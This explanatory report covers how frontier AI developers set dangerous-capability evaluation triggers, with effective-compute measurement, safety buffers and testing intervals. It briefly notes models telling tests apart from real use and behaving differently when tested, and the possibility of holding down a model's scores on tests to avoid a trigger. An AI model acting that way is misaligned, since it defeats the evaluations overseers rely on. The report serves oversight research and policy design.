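# Triggers for dangerous-capability evaluations: how frontier AI developers set them and whether they bind

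## What an evaluation trigger is and where the practice came from

An evaluation trigger is a condition that makes a dangerous-capability evaluation of an artificial intelligence (AI) model due. These evaluations test frontier models, the industry's term for the most capable general-purpose models, for abilities that could enable harm on a very large scale, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks, or spreading from machine to machine without human help. A trigger can be a date, an event such as a product launch, or a set amount of growth in the computation behind a model. Starting in 2023, several developers wrote numerical triggers into their safety frameworks, the published policies that explain how they evaluate and limit catastrophic risk. By mid-2026, the published frameworks had largely dropped the numbers.

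The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an industry body's survey of current practice, describes evaluations as structured tests of what a model can do in a given domain. Their cost varies a good deal. A developer can cheaply ask the model multiple-choice questions about a hazardous subject, or spend more to recruit people and compare how far they get on a task with and without the model's help. Anthropic (2023), the developer of the Claude models, allowed in its first Responsible Scaling Policy for running simple tests first and thorough ones only where the simple ones gave warning signs.

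### Why one test before release is not enough

A model can do harm before the public gets access to it. A trained model is essentially a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. Anthropic counted theft among what it called containment risks, the risks of merely possessing a powerful model. It also included the risk that a model escapes while the developer is using it internally. The UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a menu of practices for AI companies, also warns about leaks, theft and internal use. If possession is already dangerous, a test just before release comes too late, because the developer needs the evidence while it is deciding whether to continue training.

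A model can also improve after the test. After the initial large training run, developers fine-tune the model (train it further on selected material), give it tools such as a web browser, or let it use more computation on each answer. The resulting improvements, called post-training gains, can make a model that was harmless in March harmful by November, without another large training run. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that progress increasingly comes from these methods.

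Test results also depend on elicitation, the work of drawing out everything a model can do by fine-tuning, careful prompting, tools or extra computation. Too little effort can make a model look safer than it is. METR (2024), a nonprofit that designs these evaluations, warned in its protocol that results mislead easily without deliberate elicitation, and that even after some effort a tester cannot rule out much stronger abilities in other circumstances. One common mistake is to read a refusal as inability. Developers train their commercial models to refuse dangerous requests, but a thief with the weights could remove the refusals by fine-tuning. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, came to treat any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, in a policy that METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes.

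Repeating the test deals with some of this, because it catches the effects of new training and new tools and lets testers use better elicitation methods. But Bengio and colleagues also report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use. Repetition does little about that, since a model that behaves differently when tested may do so every time.

### When to test, and what result matters

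A trigger determines when a developer tests a model, whereas a capability threshold is the level of ability at which the developer considers stronger safeguards necessary. Anthropic's 2023 policy had both. The trigger was a fourfold growth in computation, which even a harmless model could set off. One of its thresholds concerned autonomy, and a model reached it by succeeding at 50 per cent, in aggregate, of a list of tasks related to surviving and replicating on its own. That figure would be the same however often Anthropic ran the tasks.

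The policies use the word "trigger" loosely. Anthropic also wrote of an evaluation threshold that "triggers" when a model scores too high, which refers to the result of an evaluation rather than its timing. Readers have to check which meaning a passage uses.

Some rules classify any model trained with more than a set amount of computation as risky. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that most frameworks prefer capability thresholds because they are more directly linked to risk. Computation's weaker link to risk matters less when it is used only to trigger an evaluation. Even a poor measure of danger can still be a usable guide to when a model should be evaluated again, provided that dangerous abilities do not appear and mature entirely between two evaluations.

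### Origins in 2023 and 2024

Most safety frameworks descend from *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which METR published when it was still called ARC Evals and was part of the Alignment Research Center. METR asked each developer to state in advance which abilities its protective measures could handle, to test for those abilities, and to stop scaling up if its models became more capable than those measures could handle. METR thought this could appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium and to people who thought it too early to worry, because development would halt only if tests found dangerous abilities.

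METR said a good policy had five components: limits (which observations would show that further scaling is unsafe), protections, evaluation, response, and accountability. For evaluation, it asked for procedures that catch early warning signs promptly, but it did not specify how often to run the tests. It expected developers to work out that and many other details by trial and error. METR acknowledged that no one could be sure of building tests that caught the early signs without constant false alarms, and it did not expect voluntary commitments to contain the risk. After readers objected that the proposal might be mistaken for a substitute for regulation, METR edited it in October 2023 to say that it was not one.

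Anthropic's policy took effect on 19 September 2023, a week before the date on METR's post, but METR, then called ARC Evals, had helped write it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely* recounts this, and Anthropic acknowledged the help in the policy. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed on 18 December. The Federation found its structure similar to METR's outline, though the terminology differed. The interval between evaluations was shorter. OpenAI wrote that it would evaluate its frontier models at every doubling of effective compute (training computation adjusted for better methods) during training runs (quoted in thezvi, *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*). Google DeepMind published its first Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

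The idea spread well beyond these three at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, where sixteen companies, including Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France in early 2025. In the UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), they also committed to define thresholds at which severe risks become intolerable and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model at all.

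The Seoul text is weak on timing. The companies promised to assess risks before deployment "and, as appropriate, before and during training". The text specifies no quantity or interval, so a company that never tested during training could argue that it had not found it appropriate. The text also describes the commitments as voluntary. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, welcomed them in the UK Government's press release that day, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), but added that regulation would have to accompany them. By December 2025 METR counted twelve companies with a published framework. Nine had some provision on when or how often to evaluate; Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA had none.

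### The five parts of a trigger

In September 2023, Anthropic committed to evaluating its models during training and fine-tuning. It would do so after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run, and also every three months, to monitor gains from fine-tuning and tools. The evaluations would test for the abilities of the next "AI Safety Level". Anthropic borrowed the idea of numbered levels from the American rules for handling dangerous pathogens. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2, so the tests looked for signs of level 3.

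| Part | What a reader should ask | Anthropic, September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | What does the developer measure? | Effective compute and, separately, calendar time |
| Interval | How much growth makes a test due? | Fourfold; three months |
| Baseline | Growth since what? | Left open; presumably the last model that Anthropic evaluated |
| Duty | What must the developer then do? | Evaluate for the next safety level, in mid-training if necessary |
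| Consequence | What happens if the developer misses the test? | No penalty |

Triggers can be based on more than computation or time. For example, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also mentions stages of development and the extent of user access.

Anthropic defined effective compute as roughly the computation that a model would have needed without any improvements in technique. Raw compute understates progress because researchers keep finding ways to get a better model from the same amount of computation. Suppose a developer finds a method that halves the computation needed for a given result, then trains its next model with that method and twice the raw computation. Effective compute has grown fourfold, so a test is due under Anthropic's clause. Anthropic proposed to estimate effective compute by tracking how model performance scales, for example how well a model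 predicts text it has not seen.

The choice of baseline can decide whether the trigger is ever met. Suppose a developer evaluates one model and then trains two more, each with three times the effective compute of the one before. The second new model has nine times the effective compute of the last evaluated model, well above the fourfold threshold. But if each model is compared only with its immediate predecessor, neither increase reaches fourfold and no evaluation is required. Measuring from the last evaluated model fits Anthropic's purpose much better, since the interval was meant to limit how much a model could grow without testing. However, the 2023 clause didn't specify the baseline, and Anthropic only later added a comparison with the last model that had undergone a comprehensive assessment.

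Anthropic committed to testing models with close to its best elicitation techniques, reasoning that someone who stole the model might use equally good ones, and to guarding against refusals that hide an ability. If a model reached the alarm level, Anthropic had to pause training unless the next level's security measures were active.

That alarm level was deliberately set below the level of real danger, leaving a safety buffer to allow for growth between tests. Anthropic's testing interval was a fourfold increase in effective compute, and it aimed for a sixfold buffer. A model just below the alarm level at one test would have grown fourfold by the next, leaving a factor of 1.5 before the level of real danger. The margin is thinner if the first test underestimated the model's capabilities, so the buffer depends on good elicitation.

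Neither the evaluation protocol nor the related procedural commitments include a penalty for a missed test. If a model had already overshot the next level, however, Anthropic planned to lock down the weights, convene senior executives, consider deletion, and hold a post-mortem. The main safeguard against lapses in procedure was a Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who would report each quarter to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with a role in Anthropic's governance. These reports would note any deficiencies, including missed tests.

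### Why a calendar alone seemed inadequate

Anthropic could have promised only to test every three months, which would be far easier to check than a trigger based on effective compute. It did not argue against that option directly, but its reasons are fairly clear from the problem it described. Developers train a new model at a much larger scale rather than enlarging one model a little every week, so most of the growth happens in a single run.

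A developer might test on 1 January, get a result just under the alarm, and train a model with ten times the effective compute before the quarter ends. On a purely quarterly schedule, the next test would fall on 1 April, when the model would already have exceeded a sixfold buffer. The fourfold clause would have required a test partway through the run, while stopping was still useful. In a quiet quarter, a quarterly schedule would require a round of tests on models that had hardly changed, and Anthropic expected serious evaluations to be very time-consuming because they would probably involve fine-tuning.

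Anthropic kept a time-based trigger to cover fine-tuning and tools, because these improvements accumulate between large training runs and effective compute may not track them well. Naver, a South Korean internet company, later combined time and compute in a similar way. According to its framework, as quoted by METR, Naver aims to evaluate its systems every quarter, or sooner if performance has risen sixfold. It uses the amount of computation as an indicator of performance because larger systems usually perform better.

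Tying tests to computation means that a test can come due in the middle of a training run. Testing a partly trained model can make it look weaker than the finished model will be, because it has not yet had its later fine-tuning and, as Anthropic warned, its performance may not rise in step with computation. For the time being, Anthropic committed to fine-tuning such models before testing them and relied on the safety buffer to cover any remaining underestimate.

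## Measuring growth in effective compute

To apply a trigger like Anthropic's fourfold clause, a developer has to estimate growth in effective compute. It can calculate this growth from raw compute and an assumed rate of technical progress, or infer it from the new model's test scores or how well the model predicts text. These methods can lead to different conclusions about whether an evaluation is due.

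### Multiplying operations by efficiency

The simplest formula is

E = C × A

where E is effective compute and C is raw compute, the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform while training the model. A is algorithmic efficiency relative to a reference date. It equals 1 on that date and 2 once better methods reach the same performance with half the operations.

C is fairly easy to work out. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), a paper on the use of compute in regulation, gives the example of an NVIDIA A100 chip, which performs 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 a week. Multiplying by the number of chips gives a rough total. For language models, a shortcut is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. By this rule, a model with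 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens takes about 6 × 10^24 operations.

A trigger depends only on growth between two models, so the reference date drops out:

E₂/E₁ = (C₂/C₁) × (A₂/A₁)

If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year and the models are t years apart, the last term is g^t. This is convenient for people outside the company, who can take g from published research. But g is an industry average, and a team that trains its new model with exactly the same methods as the old one gains no efficiency, whatever the average is.

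### Reading the figure off a scaling law

A developer can measure its own gain instead. The usual yardstick is loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text that it has not seen. As long as the developer keeps to one recipe (the same design, data and training method), loss falls with compute along a fairly smooth curve, called a scaling law:

L(C) = L₀ + a·C^(−b)

L₀ is a floor that no amount of compute can get below, because text is partly unpredictable. The developer estimates L₀, a and b by training several models of different sizes with the old recipe. It then trains the new model, measures its loss, and solves for the compute that the old recipe would have needed to do as well:

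E = (a / (L_new − L₀))^(1/b)

Dividing by the old model's compute gives the growth, and a cancels:

growth = ((L_old − L₀) / (L_new − L₀))^(1/b)

A hypothetical example shows how sensitive this calculation is. Suppose the floor, L₀, is 1.70, b is 0.15 and the old model's loss is 2.00. If the new model's loss is 1.95, the distance from the floor has shrunk from 0.30 to 0.25 and effective compute has grown about 3.4 times, which is not enough to set off a fourfold trigger. If the loss is 1.94, growth is about 4.4 times and the trigger fires. An error in the floor can also change whether the trigger fires. With L₀ at 1.75 and b unchanged, a loss of 1.95 gives growth of about 4.4 times.

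The floor is hard to estimate. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) generally left it out of their models in *Algorithmic progress in language models* because they could not estimate it well from their data, though they found that this made little difference to their estimate of the overall rate of progress. A developer with a clean set of training runs should be able to estimate the floor better, but it would still be extrapolating to a scale at which nobody has run the old recipe.

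The efficiency gain is the same at every scale if the old and new recipes have the same floor and the same b. If the new recipe has a larger b, the gain increases with compute, and a comparison between two small models will understate the gain for a large one. This seems to happen in practice. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates total efficiency gains of about 3,360 times over a decade, but finds that the gain could be as little as 20 times for models trained with only 10^16 operations. A University of Chicago team, writing in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, likewise found that the largest historical advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate. So a developer that wants a reliable estimate of A has to do some fairly large comparison runs.

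### Anthropic's version, based on tests

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), in force from 15 October of that year, tied effective compute to performance on tests. Anthropic would first make a preliminary assessment of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo a comprehensive assessment. One way for a model to qualify was to perform notably better on automated tests in risk-relevant domains, which Anthropic defined as a fourfold or greater increase in effective compute. (A separate, time-based condition covered fine-tuning and similar gains.)

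In a footnote, Anthropic defined a K-fold increase in effective compute to mean that a pretrained model (one that has been through only the initial large training run) improves on relevant tasks as much as the baseline model would have with K times the training compute. Anthropic planned to track this during pre-training on a weighted combination of datasets relevant to its capability thresholds, such as coding and science. In the same footnote, it called the method an open research question and said it might replace the metric.

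On this definition, a model with five times the raw compute of its predecessor would not meet the condition if it did no better on the tests, while one that did much better would meet it even with no extra compute. The footnote doesn't give a procedure for measuring this, but the definition largely implies one. Anthropic would have to score models it had trained with the baseline recipe at several scales, plot score against compute, and find the point on the curve that matches the new model's score.

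Test scores are hard to convert into effective compute near the top of a test, where the curve flattens and a gain of one percentage point could represent a small increase in compute or an enormous one. The result also depends on how the developer weights the tests, and the footnote gives no weights. If a new model shows sixfold growth on coding and twofold growth on science, a developer that weights the two equally and takes the geometric mean gets about 3.5. A fourfold trigger would then not fire, even though growth on coding is well past fourfold.

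Anthropic used the same scale for two other decisions. If a model fell just short of a capability threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold growth until stronger safeguards were ready. If Anthropic could not yet provide the security that a model required, it would not train another of "comparable or greater" capability, which it defined as having at least as much effective compute. Because that definition leaves no margin, a small measurement error could decide whether training has to pause. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* kept the fourfold clause.

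### Who could repeat the measurement

Heim and Koessler think effective compute is best suited to use inside companies, and they recommend against using it in regulation for now. Outsiders lack standard methods and sufficient access to models to measure it. Companies also have a reason to keep the figure private, because anyone who knows both a model's raw and effective compute can work out how far the company's methods have advanced.

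*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) allows a rough check from public data. It fits 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks (standard tests), to a formula in which each score depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. This puts all the models on one capability scale, even those that were never tested on the same benchmark. To estimate how capability rises with compute, the paper uses three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one recipe. The average slope, k, was 0.168 units of capability for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute. With methods held fixed, a capability gain of Δ is therefore equivalent to multiplying compute by exp(Δ/k).

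On their scale, Claude 3 Opus scores 1.67, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1.81, and the October 2024 version scores 1.97. The formula puts the June model at about 2.3 times the effective compute of Opus and the October model at about 6 times. The slope ranges from 0.12 to 0.20 across the Llama families, but any slope in that range puts the June model below four times the effective compute of Opus and the October model above it. These estimates cannot settle whether Anthropic was required to run a test, because the scores are for finished products after fine-tuning, while Anthropic's definition covers pretrained models, and nobody outside Anthropic knows whether Claude's slope resembles Llama's.

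| Method | What it needs | Who outside the company could repeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw compute times an efficiency rate | Operations for both models, the time between them, a published rate | Anyone, if the company discloses its compute |
| Loss and a scaling law | Several runs of the old recipe, one set of unseen text, the new model's loss | Almost nobody, without the recipe, the data and the chips |
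| Automated tests, as in Anthropic's clause | The tests and their weights, scores for the old recipe at several scales | An evaluator with access to the pretrained models and the company's curve |
| Public benchmark scale | Published scores, a slope from other models | Anyone, but only for finished models |

### How fast efficiency improves

The first method requires choosing a yearly rate, and published central estimates range from under 3 times to about 60 times.

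The most widely used figure comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues. They collected the losses of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on Wikipedia text and the Penn Treebank, an older collection of text, and fitted a scaling law in which a model's parameters and data become more "effective" by a fixed percentage each year. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means it fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year, which people usually round to 3, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3.

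The authors acknowledge that better methods and bigger models tended to arrive together, which makes their effects hard to separate. The fit also cannot separate better algorithms from better data, and it describes progress over several years, so they do not consider it reliable for shorter periods. Triggers usually cover shorter periods. The problem is worse if progress comes in jumps, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests that it does. At 2023 levels of compute, the switch from an older design called the LSTM to the transformer, which nearly all language models now use, accounts for 72 per cent of the measured gains on a logarithmic scale. A better way of dividing compute between model size and data accounts for most of the rest, and most six-month periods in that decade would have included neither change.

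The 8.4-month figure is still in use. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes it among four estimates, alongside a halving time of 9 months for image classification. The same paper cites a study that retrained historical designs with and without particular innovations and found a much lower rate of progress.

The benchmark scale gives a higher figure. In their 2025 paper, Ho and colleagues compared capability with training compute for frontier models and estimated a gain of about 6 times a year. The range is 1 to 50 times, and most of it comes from uncertainty in k, the slope of capability against compute. If extra compute adds little capability, better methods must account for more of the observed progress. The slopes from the first two Llama families imply gains of 5 and 4 times a year, while the slope from Llama 3.1 implies 20. Ho and colleagues were suspicious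 of the Llama 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to exclude it. Their central estimate rose to 9 times a year when they tracked the models with the most efficient methods instead of the most capable models.

The highest estimates are in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). For models released between 2023 and 2025, the author tracked the smallest amount of compute used to reach each of several levels on an index of benchmark scores. The median decline was 16-fold a year, and a weighted mean was about 60-fold. The author expected a 20-fold decline over the following year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200.

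As the author notes, these figures measure catch-up, meaning how quickly others can cheaply match an existing capability, rather than growth in effective compute. Catching up can be faster than advancing the frontier because followers can train on the leading model's output and already know that the goal is achievable. The individual results also vary widely: the slope for one capability level implies a gain of about 2 times a year, while the slope for the level just below it implies about 30,000 times. One commenter took this spread as a sign that the method was unreliable, but agreed that 3 times a year was too low for catch-up.

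According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the compute needed for a given capability falls severalfold each year, possibly tenfold or more, but relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could shift some estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer tested a model six months ago and has now trained another with 1.3 times the raw compute. The efficiency gain over that half year is the square root of the yearly rate.

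| Estimate | Gain per year | Gain in six months | Growth in effective compute | Twofold trigger | Fourfold trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 1.7× | 2.3× | Fires | Does not fire |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6× | 2.4× | 3.2× | Fires | Does not fire |
| MIRI, median | 16× | 4.0× | 5.2× | Fires | Fires |

Of the three rates, only the catch-up rate sets off the fourfold trigger, and it is the least appropriate for this purpose. The trigger requires a yearly gain of more than about 9.5 times. At 9 times a year, the higher of the two central estimates in the 2025 paper, effective compute grows 3.9 times, and a developer that had used 1.35 times the raw compute instead of 1.3 would have had to run a test. Across the paper's full range of 1 to 50 times a year, growth could be anywhere from 1.3 to 9.2 times.

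The twofold trigger is more likely to fire because it needs a yearly gain of only about 2.4 times, but it is not certain to. If the 3,360-fold gain is spread evenly over its decade, the rate is about 2.25 times a year and growth is 1.95, just short of the twofold trigger. The low end of the 2024 confidence interval gives 1.7.

A company that measures its own models does not need these industry averages, but the example shows a problem for anyone checking from outside. If raw compute had grown modestly, the company could say that a fourfold trigger had not been met, a critic could say that it had, and both could cite published research. If raw compute alone has grown fourfold, the trigger has been met whichever estimate is used, provided that the new methods are no worse than the old ones.

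### Training compute as a proxy for risk

This effort makes sense only if compute is related to danger. Heim and Koessler argue that raw training compute is the best available first filter for deciding which models deserve scrutiny. Scaling laws link it to loss, lower loss tends to bring greater capability, and more capable models can do more harm. It is easy to calculate, and a company cannot easily cut it to escape scrutiny without making its model worse. Companies that rent out computing power can verify it without seeing the model's design or data. Developers plan large training runs carefully, so they can estimate it before they begin.

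Effective compute lacks some of these advantages. A developer can measure it during a training run, from a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model at one point in its training), but can only forecast it beforehand, and Heim and Koessler consider such forecasts highly unreliable. If the measure rests on test scores, a company could game it by choosing convenient tests or holding down a model's performance on them. However, effective compute is more closely linked to capability. In a first-pass ranking of possible metrics, Heim and Koessler rate the correlation with risk as "medium to high" for effective compute and "medium" for raw compute.

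The main objection to both is that they reveal little about specific abilities. Heim and Koessler concede much of this. Compute correlates with loss, loss with capability and capability with risk, but none of these correlations is perfect, so they call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk. Some abilities have got worse as models grew, at least for a while, and others have seemed to appear suddenly. Part of that suddenness comes from how people score the tests. If a task takes ten steps, a model that gets each step right 70 per cent of the time completes the task about 3 per cent of the time, and one that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time completes it 35 per cent of the time. Steady improvement at each step therefore looks like a jump in the result, and the result matters most to someone worried about an attack that needs all ten steps. The Federation of American Scientists also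 warned that nobody can confidently predict which abilities further scaling will bring, and that smaller models could turn out to be more capable than larger ones.

The benchmark scale in the 2025 paper by Ho and colleagues gives each model a single capability figure. That figure predicted scores well on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, with an average R² of 0.81 (1 would be a perfect fit), but it missed some differences between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on a software engineering benchmark, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on one that involves images. Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. These results are fairly good evidence that compute is a guide to general ability, but weaker evidence that it is a guide to dangerous abilities, since Ho and colleagues say their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning.

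For an evaluation trigger, these weaknesses matter most if a dangerous ability develops while measured growth stays small. The best-known cause is gains made after pre-training, but it can also happen during pre-training. For example, a developer might add a large collection of virology papers to its training data without using more compute. Raw compute would show no growth, and loss on general text would hardly move. Anthropic's version could detect the change, but only if the weighted datasets included enough biology.

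## Choosing the interval: two, four or six times

A developer that measures growth in effective compute has to decide how much growth to allow between tests. Anthropic chose a factor of four, OpenAI two and Google DeepMind six. Any of these intervals is safe only if the safety buffer is larger than the total gain in capability that can occur between two tests.

### The buffer inequality

With every term written as a multiple of effective compute, the condition is

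r × m × t × u < B

B is the buffer and r is the interval. The term m allows for measurement error. If a developer measures fourfold growth when the true figure is 5.2, m is 1.3. The term t is the factor by which the model grows during testing, and it equals 1 if training stops for the test. The term u allows for weak elicitation. If the testers get no more out of a model than a better team would get out of one with two-thirds of the effective compute, u is 1.5. Gains from later fine-tuning and tools would add another factor.

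Anthropic's margin of 1.5, the sixfold buffer divided by the fourfold interval, had to cover m, t and u together. Anthropic said it made the buffer larger than the interval so that training could continue safely during the evaluations, so it had t in mind. But a measurement error of 30 per cent, about what a slightly wrong loss floor caused in the earlier example, would leave a margin of 1.15.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* left a smaller margin. Google planned to design early warning tests that it was confident a model would set off before coming within a sixfold increase of the dangerous level, so the buffer is at least as large as the sixfold interval. If it is no larger, the inequality fails even when training stops for the test, the measurement is exact and the elicitation is perfect. "Confident" may imply some extra margin, but Google didn't quantify it.

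OpenAI required safeguards when a model reached a risk level or when the company forecast that it would, but had no buffer clause. In one of its example scenarios, staff discover a better prompting technique, revise their estimates and project that a model will reach "critical" cybersecurity risk within six months. The company then holds back development until it has mitigations. A forecast can serve the same purpose as a buffer, but only if it correctly predicts how fast the ability will grow.

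A developer can know some terms on the left-hand side better than others. The developer chooses r, can work out t from its training schedule, and can get some idea of m by repeating the measurement with different assumptions. If a better method turns up, it can discover that u was large, but it can't show that u is small.

B is harder still, because it depends on how quickly a dangerous ability grows with compute. A developer could estimate this by testing several smaller models and extrapolating. Suppose that a model is dangerous when it succeeds at half of a set of tasks, and that the alarm goes off at 20 per cent. The odds of success then have to rise fourfold, from 1:4 to 1:1. If the odds grow in proportion to effective compute raised to the power β, the buffer is

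B = 4^(1/β)

The buffer is about 6 when β is 0.77, 4 when β is 1, and 2 when β is 2. With β at 1, a fourfold interval uses up the whole buffer. The same alarm on the same tasks can therefore give a comfortable buffer or almost none, depending on how steeply the ability rises.

Under METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template for developers whose models are still below the frontier, the developer fits scaling laws to forecast how much training compute its models would need to exceed the thresholds. The template sets these thresholds conservatively because simple benchmarks only approximate risky abilities. Anthropic seems to have expected to correct its buffer over time. If an alarm turned out to be too cautious, with a buffer of more than six times, the company would build new evaluations and update the policy before resuming training.

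A model could also be just below the alarm threshold in every domain at once, a problem that no estimate of a single buffer can solve. SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, raised this in comments on OpenAI's framework and thought that such a model might well be more dangerous than one above the threshold in a single domain.

### How often each rule requires a test

If effective compute rises a hundredfold, a twofold rule requires six tests after the starting point, a fourfold rule requires three, and a sixfold rule requires two. The last test comes at 64 times the starting level under the twofold and fourfold rules, and at 36 times under the sixfold rule.

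The time between tests depends on how fast effective compute grows. Suppose raw compute grows by a factor of 5 each year and efficiency by a factor of 3, so effective compute grows by a factor of 15. If a test is due each time effective compute grows by a factor of r, the wait in months is 12 × ln(r) / ln(15).

| Interval | Tests over a hundredfold rise | Average wait at 15× a year | Left over from a sixfold buffer |
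|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 6 | 3.1 months | 3× |
| 4× | 3 | 6.1 months | 1.5× |
| 6× | 2 | 7.9 months | Nothing |

If efficiency grew 6 times a year instead of 3, the waits would shrink to about 2.4, 4.9 and 6.3 months.

If effective compute grows steadily at 15 times a year, it almost doubles every quarter, so the three-month clauses that Anthropic and Google attached to their compute triggers would require a test about as often as a twofold rule. A fourfold or sixfold clause makes a difference mainly when a single training run increases effective compute by a lot.

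Suppose a developer tests a model that turns out to be just below the alarm, then spends 100 days training a new one to 15 times its effective compute, at an even pace. With a sixfold buffer, the new model could become dangerous on day 40. Under a twofold rule, a test is due on day 13, so the testers have nearly four weeks to produce a result. Under a fourfold rule, it is due on day 27, and they have 13 days. If the developer underestimates growth by the 30 per cent mentioned above, the fourfold test starts on day 35 and they have five days. Under a sixfold rule, the test is due on day 40, and they have no time.

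The fourfold rule also does not require a test of the finished model in this run. Its next test would be due at 16 times the starting level, which the model never reaches, so only the quarterly clause or a separate rule about releases could require one.

### The argument over two and four

The developers published very little about how they picked their numbers. Anthropic's evaluation protocol explains why the buffer should be larger than the interval, but not why the interval should be fourfold. Anthropic said higher safety levels might call for more frequent evaluation, such as at every twofold increase. OpenAI wrote that it would test as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in capability, including after a more than twofold increase or a major algorithmic breakthrough. That is a reason to test often, but it doesn't show that changes become non-trivial at a doubling. METR's original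 outline had left the frequency to developers.

Google gave no reason for six either, but it estimated that a sixfold increase in effective compute corresponds to a model about 2 to 2.5 times as large. This fits the rule that compute is proportional to parameters times data. If a developer increases both by the same factor, a sixfold increase in compute multiplies each by the square root of 6, or about 2.4, and a fourfold increase doubles each.

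In a 2023 online discussion, one reader asked why Anthropic had chosen four times, and wanted to know what a model with three times the training compute of GPT-4 could do. Anthropic's compute clause would not have required an evaluation at that interval. Another reader asked whether a developer could realistically test throughout training, with the fine-tuning this involves, without making training far too slow or expensive.

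SaferAI argued more directly for the shorter interval, calling OpenAI's twofold rule a substantial improvement on Anthropic's fourfold one. Its argument was that in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from the text it is given without further training, had fully emerged over a fivefold increase in compute. SaferAI reasoned that something else could therefore change a model's risk over a threefold increase or less, which made Anthropic's interval "potentially unsafe".

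The research that SaferAI cited, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), describes a narrower window. It studied 34 language models over the course of training and measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token (word fragment) of a passage than the 50th. In models with more than one layer, most of this ability developed abruptly between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training data. At the same time, the models formed "induction heads", components that find an earlier appearance of the current token and copy whatever came after it. For a model of fixed size, doubling the data doubles the compute, so the change took place within about one doubling of training compute.

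If an ability takes a fivefold increase to develop, a fourfold rule guarantees one test while it is developing and a twofold rule guarantees two. SaferAI's figure is therefore a stronger argument against Google's sixfold rule than against Anthropic's fourfold one. If an ability takes only a doubling to develop, even a twofold rule may lead to tests only at the beginning and end.

The finding is also an awkward analogy for a frontier model. In large models the window came perhaps 1 to 2 per cent of the way through training, and Olsson and colleagues measured those models at only about 15 points in training. Any model a developer has already trained and tested will have passed this stage long before. The finding shows that a general ability can arrive quickly within a run, and Olsson and colleagues suggested that dangerous behaviour might do the same. It doesn't show how quickly a dangerous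 ability would appear between one generation of models and the next.

Later work makes it harder to treat any one window as typical. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) reports that in models with about a billion active parameters, induction circuits reached their final size after about 6 billion tokens on one dataset and 20 to 23 billion on another. A separate change in how the models direct their attention was sharp in one design and gradual in another trained on the same data. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that the timing also depends on how much text a model processes at each training step. Two runs with equal compute can therefore differ in whether induction circuits have formed.

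### Whether abilities arrive suddenly

The wider dispute is about whether abilities appear suddenly as models get larger. In 2022 Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if models perform at chance up to a certain scale and then do significantly better. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which summarises the debate, gives multi-step reasoning as an example. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the scoring can create the jump. Tests that give credit only for an exact answer show sharp improvements, as in the ten-step task described earlier, while the probability of each correct token rises smoothly.

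If that reply is right, a developer setting an interval can follow the smooth measure, see improvement well before the model completes any dangerous task, and estimate the buffer from the trend. The smooth score is the better warning, but the developer still has to convert it into a level of danger, because the all-or-nothing score is closer to the harm. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) observes that the dispute is partly about what a score means for actual mastery of a task, not only about its mathematical form.

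Several later papers found jumps in performance that remain when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored partly trained models on two sets of multiple-choice exam questions, using the probability each model assigned to the correct answer and a measure of its prediction error. Both measures improved only after the model's training loss fell below a certain threshold, just as accuracy did. A developer already tracks loss, so it could test more often as a model nears a known threshold, but it wouldn't know the threshold for an ability that no model has yet shown.

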